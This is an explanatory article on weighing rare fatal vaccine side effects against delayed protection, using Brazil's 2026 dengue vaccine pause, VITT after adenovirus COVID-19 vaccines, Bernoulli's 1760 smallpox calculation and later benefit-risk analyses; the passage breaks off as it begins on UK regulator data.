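# Weighing a rare side effect against a delay in protection: how to compare expected deaths

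## The choice between a rare side effect and a period without protection

Vaccines and other preventive measures protect large numbers of people and, very occasionally, kill someone. When a health authority learns that a measure already in use may be doing this, it can carry on, restrict the measure to some groups, pause it during an investigation, or withdraw it. Every option except carrying on spares people a small risk from the measure but leaves people, often the same ones, exposed to the disease for longer. Epidemiologists and ethicists compare the options by estimating how many people would die under each. Most of the arithmetic is easy, but choosing the right things to compare is hard, and it has to be done while the data are still poor.

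Brazil made such a decision on 8 June 2026, when its health ministry suspended a new single-dose vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease, after two recipients had died. According to The Star's *Brazil suspends new dengue vaccine after two suspicious deaths* (2026), 501,044 people had received the vaccine by then, and the health minister, Alexandre Padilha, said that the data could not show whether it had caused the deaths but were "a warning signal". On 1 December, the investigation still had no conclusion and no end date, according to *Suspensão da vacina da dengue do Butantan no Brasil completa seis meses* on the Brazilian news site Bahia Notícias.

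### Policy, alternative and expected deaths

A fair comparison sets the policy under consideration against the alternative, which is what the authority would actually do instead. In Brazil, the policy was to pause vaccination and the alternative was to continue it. A world in which nobody dies of either the vaccine or the disease is not a valid comparison because it is not an available option.

The quantity to compare is expected deaths, which is the number of people exposed to a risk multiplied by each person's probability of dying from it, added up over groups whose risks differ. In an invented example, a million people have not yet been vaccinated. A vaccine gives complete protection from the day of the injection and kills 2 recipients per million. The disease kills 10 of every million unprotected people each month for a year.

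| Course | Deaths from the vaccine | Deaths from the disease | Total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone now | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait a month, then vaccinate everyone | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Never vaccinate | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The bottom row is what people usually mean by doing nothing, and it has by far the highest death toll. The ethicists Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues write that "time is lives" in a pandemic, since a person is at higher risk of death in each week they remain unvaccinated (*Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*, 2022).

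In the middle row, waiting a month adds ten disease deaths and does not prevent the two vaccine deaths, since everybody receives the same vaccine in the end. A delay can be worthwhile only if it brings some benefit, such as better evidence about the side effect or a safer product.

Suppose a second vaccine protects equally well and kills nobody. If there is enough of it for everyone today, the authority should switch at once, since pausing the first vaccine would leave nobody unprotected. If the second vaccine will arrive in a month, waiting for it would lead to 10 deaths from the disease and prevent 2 from the first vaccine. If there is enough today for half the people, with the rest to follow in a month, making the other half wait would lead to 5 deaths, while giving them the first vaccine now would lead to 1. The side effect and the disease are the same in all three cases, so the best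 choice differs only because of what people would receive instead. The death rate from the disease matters too. If it were 1 per million each month, waiting a month for the safer vaccine would lead to one death and prevent two.

Pugh and his co-authors make the same point about real vaccines. Suspending one vaccine may do little harm when others are safe, effective and available, but when supplies are short, as they were in early 2021, it predictably delays protection for some people. Bahia Notícias reports that Brazil's public health system offers its other dengue vaccine, Qdenga, only at ages 10 to 14, so adults who rely on that system have no substitute for the suspended vaccine.

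The table includes a vaccine's direct benefit, which is protection for the person who receives it, but leaves out its indirect benefit, which is protection for others because the recipient is less likely to pass the infection on. If the unprotected million also infected people outside the group, three of whom died each month, a month's wait would lead to 13 deaths, not 10. Governments rely on the indirect benefit when they ask low-risk people to get vaccinated. Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, acknowledged in her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* that the state had asked people to be vaccinated partly to protect others, and concluded that it therefore owed proper support to the few whom the vaccines harmed.

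Most people blame an authority more heavily for a death caused by the vaccine, which follows from an act, than for a death from the disease during a pause, which follows from an omission. Comparing expected deaths gives the two equal weight.

### Rates, background rates and signals

The vaccine risk in the example is the probability of dying from one dose, 2 per million, and a person faces it once, at the injection. The disease risk is a rate, 10 deaths per million people per month, so it builds up for as long as a person stays unprotected. The two numbers cannot be compared until someone chooses the period over which to count the disease deaths.

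The group of people a rate covers matters just as much. Gonzalo Vecina Neto, the first president of Anvisa, Brazil's medicines regulator, criticised the length of the pause in dengue vaccination by comparing perhaps one death in 500,000 doses with 500 deaths in 500,000 cases of dengue. His second figure is about right as a risk per case, since Brazil recorded 6.4 million cases and 5,972 deaths in 2024, according to Gavi's *Single-dose dengue vaccine 'will help Amazon communities'*. But doses go to people who may never catch dengue. About 3% of Brazil's roughly 210 million inhabitants were recorded as cases that year, so 500,000 typical Brazilians would have had about 15,000 cases and 14 deaths.

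Fourteen against one or two still favours the vaccine, but by a far smaller margin than 500 to one. The fourteen is a rough figure, and it would be lower in an ordinary year, because the 2024 epidemic was the largest Brazil had ever had, and higher if protection lasted several years. The national death toll also includes people over 59, for whom the regulator had not approved the vaccine.

The estimate of deaths caused by the vaccine is no more certain, because people also fall ill and die after vaccination for unrelated reasons. The background rate is how often an illness occurs in similar people who have not been vaccinated. Suppose a certain kind of stroke strikes three unvaccinated people per million each month. Among a million newly vaccinated people, about three would have that stroke within a month even if the vaccine had no effect. If doctors report five, the vaccine may have caused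 two of them, or none, because with an average of three, chance alone produces five or more in nearly one month out of five.

Five strokes would be a safety signal, an early, unconfirmed indication that a product may cause a harm. Signals are much easier to interpret when the illness is almost unknown in unvaccinated people, because even a few cases are then strong evidence that the vaccine caused them. The Brazilian deaths were harder to interpret. A man of 58 developed a fever five days after his dose and then symptoms of severe dengue, in a country where dengue is common. A woman of 48 developed an inflammation of the brain and its membranes 19 days after hers. Renato Kfouri, vice-president of the Brazilian immunisation society, told reporters that detailed tests had since found signs of a possible bacterial infection in the blood of one of the two, so investigators could not confirm the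 vaccine as the sole cause.

### VITT

The best-studied deadly and very rare vaccine side effect is vaccine-induced immune thrombotic thrombocytopenia (VITT), in which blood clots form while the blood runs short of platelets, the cell fragments that start clotting. Doctors first recognised it in early 2021 in people who had received the AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson vaccine against COVID-19. Both vaccines carry instructions for a coronavirus protein into cells using an adenovirus, a relative of common cold viruses, that has been altered so that it cannot multiply. In a few recipients, the immune system then makes antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. The antibodies activate platelets, and clots form in unusual places, especially the veins that drain the brain and the abdominal organs. Because the clots use up platelets, the patient can bleed at the same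 time. Symptoms such as a severe headache or abdominal pain usually begin 5 to 30 days after the injection. According to *Diagnostic Reassessment of a Historical Case of Atypical Heparin-Induced Thrombocytopenia*, patients die when a clotted vein in the brain bleeds, pressure builds up inside the skull, or the clotting becomes too extensive.

The error went unexplained until February 2026, when Jing Jing Wang of Flinders University in Australia and colleagues showed, in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, that it starts with an ordinary antibody against one adenovirus protein. In people who carry either of two versions of a particular antibody gene, a single mutation in the cells that make this antibody can redirect it towards platelet factor 4. When the team reversed the mutation in the laboratory, the antibody stopped causing clots. A natural adenovirus infection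 can, rarely, set off the same disorder, so even here the background rate is not quite zero. *VITT Pathophysiology* (Petito and Gresele, 2025) also lists reports of similar disorders after other vaccines, including mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, but only the two adenovirus vaccines have a firmly established link.

Estimates of how often VITT occurs vary by country and vaccine. *Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia (VITT)* (Siniscalchi, Basaglia and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 to 2 cases per 100,000 recipients. *Recombinant Anti-PF4 Antibodies Derived from Patients with Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombocytopenia and Thrombosis* gives one case in 26,500 to one in 127,300 first doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and one in 263,000 doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in the United States. The share of patients who died fell from over 40% early on to below 10–15% in later groups, once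 doctors knew what to look for and how to treat it. At 1 to 2 cases per 100,000 recipients, those shares imply roughly 4 to 8 deaths per million recipients at the start and at most 1 to 3 later, so the 2 per million in the invented example is realistic.

### What was known at the time

Nobody could have used those VITT figures in a calculation in January 2021. Trials enrol thousands or tens of thousands of people, and harms this rare are unlikely to show up among so few, as the Oxford epidemiologists Prieto-Alhambra, Jodicke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Covid-19 vaccines*, an expert report for the UK inquiry. Brazil's dengue vaccine was tested on just over 16,000 volunteers. Even if every one of them had received the vaccine, a harm that strikes one recipient in 100,000 would have had about an 85% chance of not appearing at all. Larger and longer trials would find more of these harms,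 but during an epidemic people would go without protection while the trials ran.

For this reason, a decision is good or bad according to what the people who made it knew, or could have found out, at the time. The outcome is a poor guide, partly because of luck. If a vaccine kills 2 people per million on average, and the deaths are independent of one another, there is about one chance in seven that nobody in a given million dies, and about the same chance that four or more do. The same decision can therefore be followed by no deaths or by four.

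Incomplete knowledge can also make a good decision turn out badly or a bad one turn out well. In the earlier case, where a safer vaccine is a month away, the authority might give the first vaccine immediately because good evidence indicates that it kills 2 people per million, while the disease would kill 10 per million during the wait. If a study a year later finds that the vaccine's true figure was 20, waiting would have saved ten lives per million, but the authority still chose correctly on the evidence it had. Another authority might pause for no good reason and lose nobody because the epidemic dies out that week. That authority was lucky, and repeating its choice would be unwise.

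Under this standard, an authority is still responsible for ignorance it could easily have remedied. How quickly a regulator can tell a real harm from the background rate depends on the records it can search, and Hallett recommended giving UK regulators up-to-date patient data from all four nations for this purpose. Each day a pause continues is also a new decision, to be judged on the evidence and the expected harm from delay at that time. Dengue in most of Brazil recedes around the middle of the year and returns with the summer rains, so a month's pause in June exposed people to much less risk than a month's pause will from December onwards. Someone could consistently defend the ministry's decision on 8 June and object to its position six months later.

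Vecina Neto does object to the length of the pause. So does Carla Domingues, who ran the national immunisation programme from 2011 to 2019 and thinks a partial assessment was due by now. Kfouri defends the time taken because the verdict will apply to a vaccine meant for millions of people. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Padilha did not say in June what it would take to bring the vaccine back.

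## Counting the deaths on each side

Padilha could have stated his condition as a sum: vaccination resumes once the deaths it should prevent clearly outnumber the deaths it may cause. The two sides look like this:

*Deaths caused* = people vaccinated × doses per person × risk of death per dose

*Deaths prevented* = people vaccinated × per-capita death rate × period at risk × effectiveness

Effectiveness here means the share of disease deaths that the vaccine prevents among the people who receive it. Subtracting the deaths the vaccine causes from the deaths it prevents gives the same answer as comparing total deaths under each course of action, as in the invented example. Within any one age group, the number of people is the same on both sides and cancels out, so figures per million are enough.

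In the week ending 5 March 2021, days before several European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine, 53 people aged 55 to 59 in England and Wales died with COVID-19 on their death certificates, according to official figures that Pugh and colleagues cite. About 4 million people were that age, so the death rate was about 13 per million per week. At that rate, 52 people per million would die in four weeks, and a vaccine with 80% effectiveness would prevent about 42 of those deaths. The early figures for VITT imply 4 to 8 deaths per million recipients. Four weeks of protection would therefore have prevented at least five times as many deaths as VITT would have caused.

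### Deaths per infection and deaths per person

News reports during an epidemic more often give the infection fatality rate, which is easy to misuse. Pugh and his co-authors put it at roughly 0.3% for unvaccinated people aged 55 to 59, or 3,000 deaths per million infections. This is a risk per infection, like Vecina Neto's figure for deaths per case of dengue. It has to be multiplied by the chance of infection during the period at risk before it can be compared with the vaccine's 4 to 8 deaths per million doses. Comparing the two figures directly makes the disease look hundreds of times deadlier than the vaccine.

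Multiplying the infection fatality rate by the share of people infected on a given day underestimates deaths over several weeks, because new people catch the virus as others recover. In mid-March 2021 about 1 person in 270 in England had the virus, which at a fatality rate of 0.3% gives 11 deaths per million. If an infection shows up on tests for about ten days, then roughly 1% of people would catch the virus in four weeks, and about 31 per million would die. The estimate from death certificates was 52 per million. The two estimates differ partly because people who died in early March had caught the virus some weeks before, when it was more common. Both are around a hundredth of the 3,000 per million that the infection fatality rate alone would suggest.

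A per-capita death rate already accounts for the chance of infection, because its denominator includes people who never caught the virus. Multiplying by that chance again understates the risk from the disease. The denominator also includes people who are already immune, so if there are many of them, the rate is lower than the risk to everyone else.

The name "infection fatality rate" adds to the confusion, because a rate has a unit of time and this quantity does not. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) makes the same point about the similar term "case fatality rate". The infection fatality rate is a probability, and it stays the same whether the epidemic is raging or nearly over.

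### Why effectiveness belongs in the sum

A vaccine can carry a smaller risk of death than the disease and still kill more people than it saves, because it may not prevent every death from the disease. Pugh and his co-authors call the difference between the two risks a "risk of harm comparison score" and use an invented case to explain what it leaves out. A disease gives a person a 40% chance of dying, and the only vaccine has a 30% chance of killing them. Comparing the risks favours the vaccine. But if a thousand such people were vaccinated and the vaccine prevented only half of the 400 expected disease deaths, it would save 200 people and kill 300. On this reckoning, the vaccine must be more than 75% effective (30 divided by 40) to save more people than it kills.

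The 75% is slightly too strict because the subtraction counts some people twice, when anyone the vaccine kills can no longer die of the disease. Of the 700 who survive the injection, 280 would die of the disease without protection. A vaccine that saves about 64% of those 280 leaves 100 deaths from the disease, which with the 300 from the injection makes 400, the same as with no vaccine. Real vaccines kill only a few recipients in a million, so the overlap is too small to matter and simple subtraction is accurate.

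Effectiveness also matters less in practice than in the invented case. When a vaccine prevents 80% or 90% of deaths and the risks differ twentyfold, leaving effectiveness out won't change which option has fewer expected deaths. It can when the risks are close, as they may be for young adults in a quiet phase of an epidemic. Trials are often too small to measure effectiveness precisely in particular groups.

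### The period at risk

The period at risk should cover the time when people's protection differs between the policy and the alternative. It starts when the vaccine begins to work and ends when its protection wears off or when they would have gained protection some other way, whichever comes first.

A risk of death is hard to interpret without the period it covers. In 2021 a BBC graphic gave a 55-year-old's risk of serious harm from the AstraZeneca vaccine as 4 in a million and the risk of dying with coronavirus as 800 in a million. At the rate of early March 2021, it would have taken about 60 weeks to reach 800 deaths per million. Someone who would be offered a different vaccine a month later faced a much smaller risk during that month. The graphic also compared serious harm from the vaccine with death from coronavirus, which made the vaccine look worse than a comparison of deaths would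 have.

### Smallpox inoculation in 1760

People have disputed how to compare an immediate risk with a drawn-out one since the mathematics for doing so was first developed. Before Edward Jenner introduced vaccination with cowpox at the end of the eighteenth century, physicians protected people from smallpox by inoculation, which meant putting matter from a patient's pustule into a healthy person's skin. The illness that followed was usually mild and gave lifelong immunity, but it killed some of those inoculated. The practice reached England around 1720 and met suspicion in France, where supporters and opponents argued about it for decades.

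Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician who had trained as a physician, turned the argument into a calculation, which colleagues read to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in April 1760. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) is an English translation. He assumed that each year smallpox infected one in eight of those who had not yet had it, that it killed one in eight of those it infected, and that both risks were the same at every age, at least up to about twenty. For deaths from all causes, he used the astronomer Edmond Halley's table for the city of Breslau, following 1,300 newborns through it.

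What he lacked was the number of children at each age who had not yet had smallpox and so could still catch it. Nobody had recorded this, so he derived it. If *ξ* children are alive at age *x*, the number who have not had the disease is

*s* = 8*ξ* / (7*e*^(*x*/8) + 1)

At age five, for example, 732 of the 1,300 are alive, and the formula gives 416 who have never had smallpox. An eighth of such children catch it each year, and an eighth of those die. Bernoulli then removed the smallpox deaths from Halley's table and let the additional survivors die of other causes at the usual rates. Without smallpox, 644 of the 1,300 would reach age 25, compared with 565 in Halley's table, and life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. He next assumed that inoculation killed one newborn in 200, which he thought was the worst case. That lowered life expectancy by less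 than two months, to 29 years 7 months.

His table also shows how the answer depends on the period. Inoculating all 1,300 at birth would kill 6.5 of them if the risk were one in 200.

| Period over which smallpox deaths are counted | Smallpox deaths among 1,300 newborns without inoculation | Deaths from inoculating all 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| First month | about 1.7 | 6.5 |
| First year | 17.1 | 6.5 |
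| First five years | 54.5 | 6.5 |
| First 24 years | 98.3 | 6.5 |

Inoculation looks like a bad choice if deaths are counted over a month, but an excellent one if they are counted over a childhood. The longer period is the right one to use because inoculation protects for life and most French children would otherwise not have been inoculated at all.

Bernoulli also calculated how dangerous inoculation would have to be before it did no good. He found 100 deaths in 943 inoculations, or a little under 11%. This is lower than the one-in-eight risk of dying once infected because inoculation would kill its victims at birth, while natural smallpox killed people later. Many children died before they could catch smallpox, and about one person in 13 died of it. In Dietz and Heesterbeek's equations, that share is the risk of dying once infected multiplied by the lifetime chance of infection, so Bernoulli's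 numbers give a lifetime chance of infection of about 62%.

Bernoulli's limit of 11% is based on years of life. A limit based on deaths would be lower, about one in 13 (8%), because at that risk inoculation would kill as many people as smallpox did. The limits differ because a newborn in Breslau could expect fewer than 27 more years of life while a five-year-old could expect about 41, so the average smallpox death took away more years than the death of a newborn from inoculation. The two methods usually agree, but for risks between about 8% and 11% they would have given Bernoulli opposite answers.

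### D'Alembert's objection

Jean d'Alembert, the French mathematician and co-editor of the *Encyclopédie*, attacked the calculation before the same academy in November 1760. In *On the Duration of Life*, he argued that someone who accepts inoculation runs a risk of perhaps one in 300 of dying within a month or less. In return, they gain a few additional years at the end of life, when old age makes them worth less. He thought a risk concentrated in so short a time should weigh more than the same risk spread over decades, but admitted that he could only guess how much more.

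To support this, d'Alembert imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the rest live another hundred years. The average player gains 50 years, more than almost anyone can otherwise expect, but who would buy a ticket? *Variole retour sur 2 siècles d'inoculation et de vaccination* (Fressoz, 2025) recounts another of his examples, in which smallpox is the only fatal disease and kills an equal number of people every year, so that nobody lives past 100 and the average life is 50 years. Inoculation kills one child in five and lets the others reach 100, which raises the average to 80. He argued that the state would gain enormously, but that perhaps no citizen would be brave or reckless enough to accept.

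Gosztonyi (2021), in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*, observes that d'Alembert seems to have overlooked what an average is. The three years gained from inoculation were an average, not an addition to the end of every life. In Bernoulli's table, about 80 more people out of 1,300 are alive at age 20, and they gain decades, while most of the others gain nothing because smallpox would not have killed them. Smallpox was not a remote danger either. On Bernoulli's assumptions, a child who had not had it faced a one in 64 chance of dying from it in any given year, so the risk from smallpox would match an inoculation risk of one in 300 in under three months, and one in 200 in under four. D'Alembert's imaginary world is persuasive because its disease is much slower, taking 20 years to kill as many people as inoculation kills in a day.

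D'Alembert's argument about age was stronger. Bernoulli had no records of the age at which people caught smallpox or died of it, and d'Alembert insisted that both risks must vary with age. Dietz and Heesterbeek later used smallpox deaths in The Hague, recorded after Bernoulli's time, to estimate the risk of infection, and found that it varied strongly with age and peaked at around seven years. D'Alembert had in mind a man of 30 who had never caught the disease. For him, the yearly danger from smallpox may have been far below one in 64, and it might have taken years for the benefit of protection to outweigh the risk of inoculation.

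The rest of d'Alembert's objection concerns values. Two courses of action can have the same expected deaths, with one causing them this week and the other over 30 years, and people may reasonably care about the difference. According to *Faith Believes, Hope Expects* (2024), Condorcet and Laplace, two of the leading mathematicians of the next generation, both saw merit in the argument. But a preference for later deaths matters little when deaths from the disease would catch up with deaths from the side effect within months. D'Alembert himself favoured inoculation. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) records that he asked for better data, and for compensation or memorial medals for the families of those whom inoculation killed. He also described a father who has his son inoculated, loses him within weeks, and finds no comfort in the statistics because he took part in the death.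 The father's distress concerns the difference between acting and not acting, which is a separate issue from timing.

### Two deaths for every three prevented

D'Alembert wanted an immediate risk to count for more. In a June 2021 paper in the journal *Vaccines*, Walach, Klement and Aukema in effect gave it more weight by counting all the reported harm but only the first few weeks of the benefit. They claimed that COVID-19 vaccination caused about two deaths for every three it prevented. The journal retracted the paper. In *The risk-benefit ratio of Covid-19 vaccines* (2022), they defended the figure and described how they had reached it.

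They estimated the benefit from a large Israeli study of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which followed people for four weeks after the first dose. They calculated that 16,000 people had to be vaccinated to prevent one death, or about six deaths prevented per 100,000. They estimated the harm from data held by Lareb, the Dutch centre that collects reports of suspected side effects, and found about four reported deaths per 100,000 vaccinations. That is about two reported deaths for every three prevented.

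The four-week window is the easier error to see. A vaccine gives little protection for the first week or two, so much of the window had passed before the benefit began, and protection then lasted for months. If the vaccine had prevented six deaths per 100,000 in every four-week period for half a year, the total would have been about 40 per 100,000. That figure is too high, since the Israeli epidemic did not stay at its winter level, but it gives an idea of how many deaths a short window can leave out. Walach and his co-authors concede they might have been "overly conservative" here.

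Their treatment of the Dutch reports is a worse mistake, because those reports were not counts of deaths caused by vaccines. *Methodology for computing the burden of disease of adverse events following immunization* (McDonald, Nijsten and colleagues, 2018) quotes the World Health Organization's definition of an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence that follows immunisation, whether or not the vaccine caused it. The risk per dose in the formula, however, has to be the risk of death that the dose causes.

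To defend their paper, the authors replaced the Israeli study with a six-month report on the vaccine's main trial, in which COVID-19 killed two of 21,921 people in the placebo group and one of 21,926 in the vaccinated group. That is one death prevented per 21,916 people, and they took it as confirmation that their original estimate was "not so far off the mark". They then used German reports of two deaths per 100,000 vaccinations, together with the Dutch figures, to conclude that vaccinating 100,000 people might save five lives and risk two to four.

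The new benefit figure is based on a difference of one death, with two deaths in the control group and one in the vaccine group. Even if the vaccine had no effect, three deaths would split at least that favourably half the time. The trial was designed to measure protection against illness and was far too small to measure protection against death.

The same trial also undermines their use of the reports. Over roughly six months, 12 people in the placebo group, or 55 per 100,000, died of something other than COVID-19. Fourteen people in the vaccinated group did, a difference that chance easily explains. With so many unrelated deaths, we might see two to four reports per 100,000 doses even if the vaccine had killed nobody.

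Walach and his co-authors made one error that favours the vaccine. The trial participants had two doses each, while the German and Dutch reports are per vaccination, so the number of reports per person should have been up to twice as high. Correcting this doesn't make their claim sound, because the reports would still be unverified. They also say that a different journal republished their original paper after a thorough re-review, and they call for active monitoring of vaccine safety across Europe. That call is sensible whatever one thinks of the ratio, because active monitoring would produce the numbers their calculation needed.

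### Errors in the counts

Coincidental deaths troubled the inoculators too. In a popular article of 1760, *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, Bernoulli noted that a London hospital had lost one in 593 of the people it inoculated. He then estimated from mortality tables that one four-year-old in 661 would die in any fortnight without inoculation, and concluded that nobody had yet shown the procedure to carry any risk. That conclusion was too strong, because the hospital's patients were of all ages and physicians probably turned the sickly away, so fewer of them should have died by coincidence. Safety investigators still use his method of comparing reported deaths with the background rate. Bernoulli suspected that physicians in England had stopped inoculating newborns mainly because the public would blame inoculation for ordinary infant deaths. By his table, 54.5 of every 1,300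 children would die of smallpox while waiting to be inoculated at five.

McDonald and colleagues explain that reports can also undercount reactions, because doctors may fail to report them, clerks may file them under the wrong illness, and some patients never see a doctor. Misfiling can also inflate a count. Estimating the deaths a vaccine has caused therefore requires multiplying the reported deaths by the share the vaccine caused, then dividing by the share of vaccine deaths that reach the database. If doctors report ten deaths per million doses, the vaccine caused a fifth of them, and half of all vaccine deaths go unreported, the true risk is four deaths per million doses. Walach and his co-authors made only the argument about under-reporting, which raises the estimate.

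Counts of disease are also incomplete. Bernoulli remarked that it was easier to learn how many people had died of smallpox than how many had caught it. When many mild cases go unrecorded, dividing deaths by recorded cases overstates the risk of dying from an infection. A per-capita death rate avoids this problem because it doesn't need the number of infections, though it still depends on doctors recognising the cause of death.

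The delay between injection and illness distorts estimates of a vaccine's risk most during a fast rollout. For example, a programme might give a million doses a week of a vaccine whose side effect affects ten recipients per million, always exactly three weeks after injection. By the end of the fourth week it has given four million doses, but only the first million recipients have had time to fall ill. Dividing ten cases by four million doses gives 2.5 per million, a quarter of the true risk. The calculation should instead include only doses given long enough ago for the side effect to have appeared, been diagnosed and been recorded.

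Early reports undercounted VITT. By 22 March 2021 the European database held 86 reports of clots in the veins of the brain or abdomen among about 25 million people vaccinated, or 3.4 per million. Later estimates run to 10 or 20 per million. Many recipients in March were still within the 5 to 30 days in which symptoms begin, and few doctors yet knew what to look for. Some of the 86 cases were probably coincidental, which would make the undercount larger. Deaths from the disease also lag infections, so in a growing epidemic the latest death rate understates the risk to unprotected people over the coming weeks.

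Even a complete and prompt count of a rare event is uncertain because the number of cases is small. McDonald and colleagues list an estimate of 1.3 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The 95% range runs from 0.03 to 7.1, a more than 200-fold difference.

Even when the ranges are wide, a cautious analyst may be able to reach a decision by taking the end of each range that is least favourable to the vaccine and checking whether the answer changes. For the English 55- to 59-year-olds, chance variation in the 53 weekly deaths gives a range of about 40 to 69. With 40 deaths a week, four weeks of protection would have prevented about 32 deaths per million, still four times the highest early estimate for VITT. Pugh and his co-authors describe a stricter possible policy, in which an authority uses a vaccine only if the lowest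 plausible estimate of its net benefit is above a set threshold. When the answer changes within the ranges, better data are most useful, and so is saying that the figures do not settle the matter.

These ranges account only for chance. A registry that receives thousands of reports can give a narrow range for the number of deaths reported per 100,000 doses, but that number may still be many times the number the vaccine caused.

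## Risk by age and by exposure

For English people in their late fifties in March 2021, having the vaccine was clearly safer. For 25-year-olds the difference in risk was much smaller, because COVID-19 was far less likely to kill them and VITT was somewhat more likely to. Averaged over all adults, a vaccine can show a net benefit even if it does net harm to some of the people who receive it.

The Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge (2021), in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine*, compares the serious clots the vaccine would cause with the intensive-care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks. If 100,000 people in their twenties and 100,000 in their sixties all received it, with the virus as common as it was in the UK that March, about 15 fewer would need intensive care and 1.3 would develop a clot. Across both groups, the vaccine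 would prevent more than eleven times as many admissions as it would cause clots. But the people in their sixties account for 14.1 of the admissions prevented and only 0.2 of the clots. Among those in their twenties, the vaccine would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 clots.

### Intensive care against clots

The Winton Centre's statisticians repeated the comparison for three levels of exposure. Low exposure means 2 new infections per 10,000 people per day, medium means 6 (roughly the UK level in February 2021), and high means 20 (roughly the peak of the winter wave). The figures below are per 100,000 people vaccinated.

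| Age | Serious clots caused | Admissions prevented, low exposure | Admissions prevented, medium exposure | Admissions prevented, high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |
| 70–79 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 26.7 | not given |

To estimate how many intensive care admissions vaccination would prevent, the statisticians started with the share of people who would catch the virus in 16 weeks, about 2% at low exposure and 20% at high exposure. They multiplied it by the share of infected people of that age who go to hospital, the share of hospital patients who need intensive care, and an assumed vaccine effectiveness of 80%. The number of clots is the same at every exposure because the risk comes from the injection. For people in their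 twenties, the admissions prevented equal the clots caused at just under 3 infections per 10,000 people per day, so the vaccine could be a net benefit to someone in February and a net harm to the same person in March if infections fell in between.

The 16-week period is also a choice. The Winton Centre cautions that the figures leave out any benefit after that, as well as long COVID, ordinary hospital admissions and protection for other people. At low exposure, the benefit to people in their twenties would take about 22 weeks to equal the risk.

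The table compares clots with intensive care admissions, which the statisticians chose because they thought them comparable in seriousness to a clot. It doesn't count deaths. By 31 March 2021 the UK had recorded 79 clots, 19 of them fatal, in 20.2 million doses, according to Full Fact's *What's going on with the AstraZeneca vaccine?* (2021). At that fatality rate, 1.1 clots would cause about 0.26 deaths. For the vaccine to prevent as many deaths at low exposure, about a third of the 0.8 admissions it prevents would have to have been fatal. That share is probably too high for patients in their twenties, so counting deaths would make the vaccine look slightly worse for them.

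Counting deaths instead of intensive care admissions would make the vaccine look much better for old people. The table shows fewer admissions prevented at ages 70 to 79 than at 60 to 69, although infection is far more dangerous to people in their seventies. Pugh and colleagues give a fatality rate of 1.7% for infected people aged 70 to 74, more than five times the figure for people in their late fifties. Doctors send fewer frail patients to intensive care, so many of those who die are not counted as admissions.

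### Deaths against deaths in Italy

Two months later, in *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60*, Palladino, Ceriotti and colleagues (2021) used Italian data to compare the deaths the AstraZeneca vaccine would prevent with those it might cause. They estimated the benefit from the rate at which COVID-19 had killed Italians of each age between late November 2020 and mid-April 2021, assuming that the vaccine would prevent 72% of such deaths for eight months.

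Estimated deaths from the vaccine combine the background rate of clotting illness at each age, the factor by which it rose in the 14 days after vaccination, and the share of cases that were fatal. Among Italians in their twenties, COVID-19 was killing 1.37 per 100,000 per year, so eight months of protection would prevent about 0.66 deaths per 100,000. Clotting illness normally affects about 1.5 per 100,000 people of that age in a fortnight. The rate after vaccination was 3.8 times as high, which adds about 4.3 cases per 100,000, and 22% of cases were fatal, giving about 0.95 deaths. The vaccine would have prevented about 0.70 deaths for each one it caused.

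Because the inputs were uncertain, the team ran the calculation 100,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. For people in their twenties, the ratio of deaths prevented to deaths caused fell between 0.27 and 2.11 in 95% of the runs. At the low end of that range, the vaccine would have killed almost four times as many people of that age as it saved, and at the high end it would have saved about twice as many as it killed.

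At ages 30 to 49 the ratio was 22.9, with a range from 10.1 to 186.4, and at 50 to 59 it was 1,577, with a range from 1,177 to 2,122. The figure for people in their fifties is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because those recently vaccinated had only 0.41 times the background rate of clotting illness, which left no excess deaths to divide by. The formula gives a ratio near 1,577 if one assumes an excess of about 1% instead. Doctors probably didn't report most ordinary clots, because they are common at that age. The vaccine is unlikely to have prevented them.

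Narrower categories avoid some of this problem. Palladino and his co-authors also repeated the comparison counting only clots in the veins that drain the brain and a disorder in which clots form throughout the small vessels, and they included reports up to 28 April instead of 16 March. Reported brain clots rose from 18 to 116 over those six weeks. The ratio was 1.48 (0.33 to 5.54) at ages 18 to 24, 22.7 (10.9 to 44.7) at 25 to 49, and 305 (110 to 852) at 50 to 59. For the youngest adults, the estimate had changed from slightly unfavourable to slightly favourable, but the range around each estimate included both outcomes.

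The calculation uses 72% efficacy, which is the figure for infection, although the paper cites over 90% against severe illness and death. Using 90% would raise the ratio for people in their twenties from 0.70 to about 0.87. The calculation also applies death rates from a bad winter to eight months that would include a summer, which makes the ratio too high. The paper estimates that if half the clots had gone unreported, the ratio would fall to 0.34 for the youngest group and 11.4 for the next.

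They concluded that Italy should offer the vaccine to everyone over 30. The figures support this if the alternative is eight months with no vaccine, but don't show that offering it was better than offering the Pfizer vaccine a few weeks later.

### Clots and deaths by age in the UK

The UK gave far more doses than Italy, and its medicines regulator, the MHRA, published its reports by age. The final count in the MHRA's *Coronavirus vaccine* covers suspected cases of major clots with low platelets after the AstraZeneca vaccine, up to 23 November 2022.

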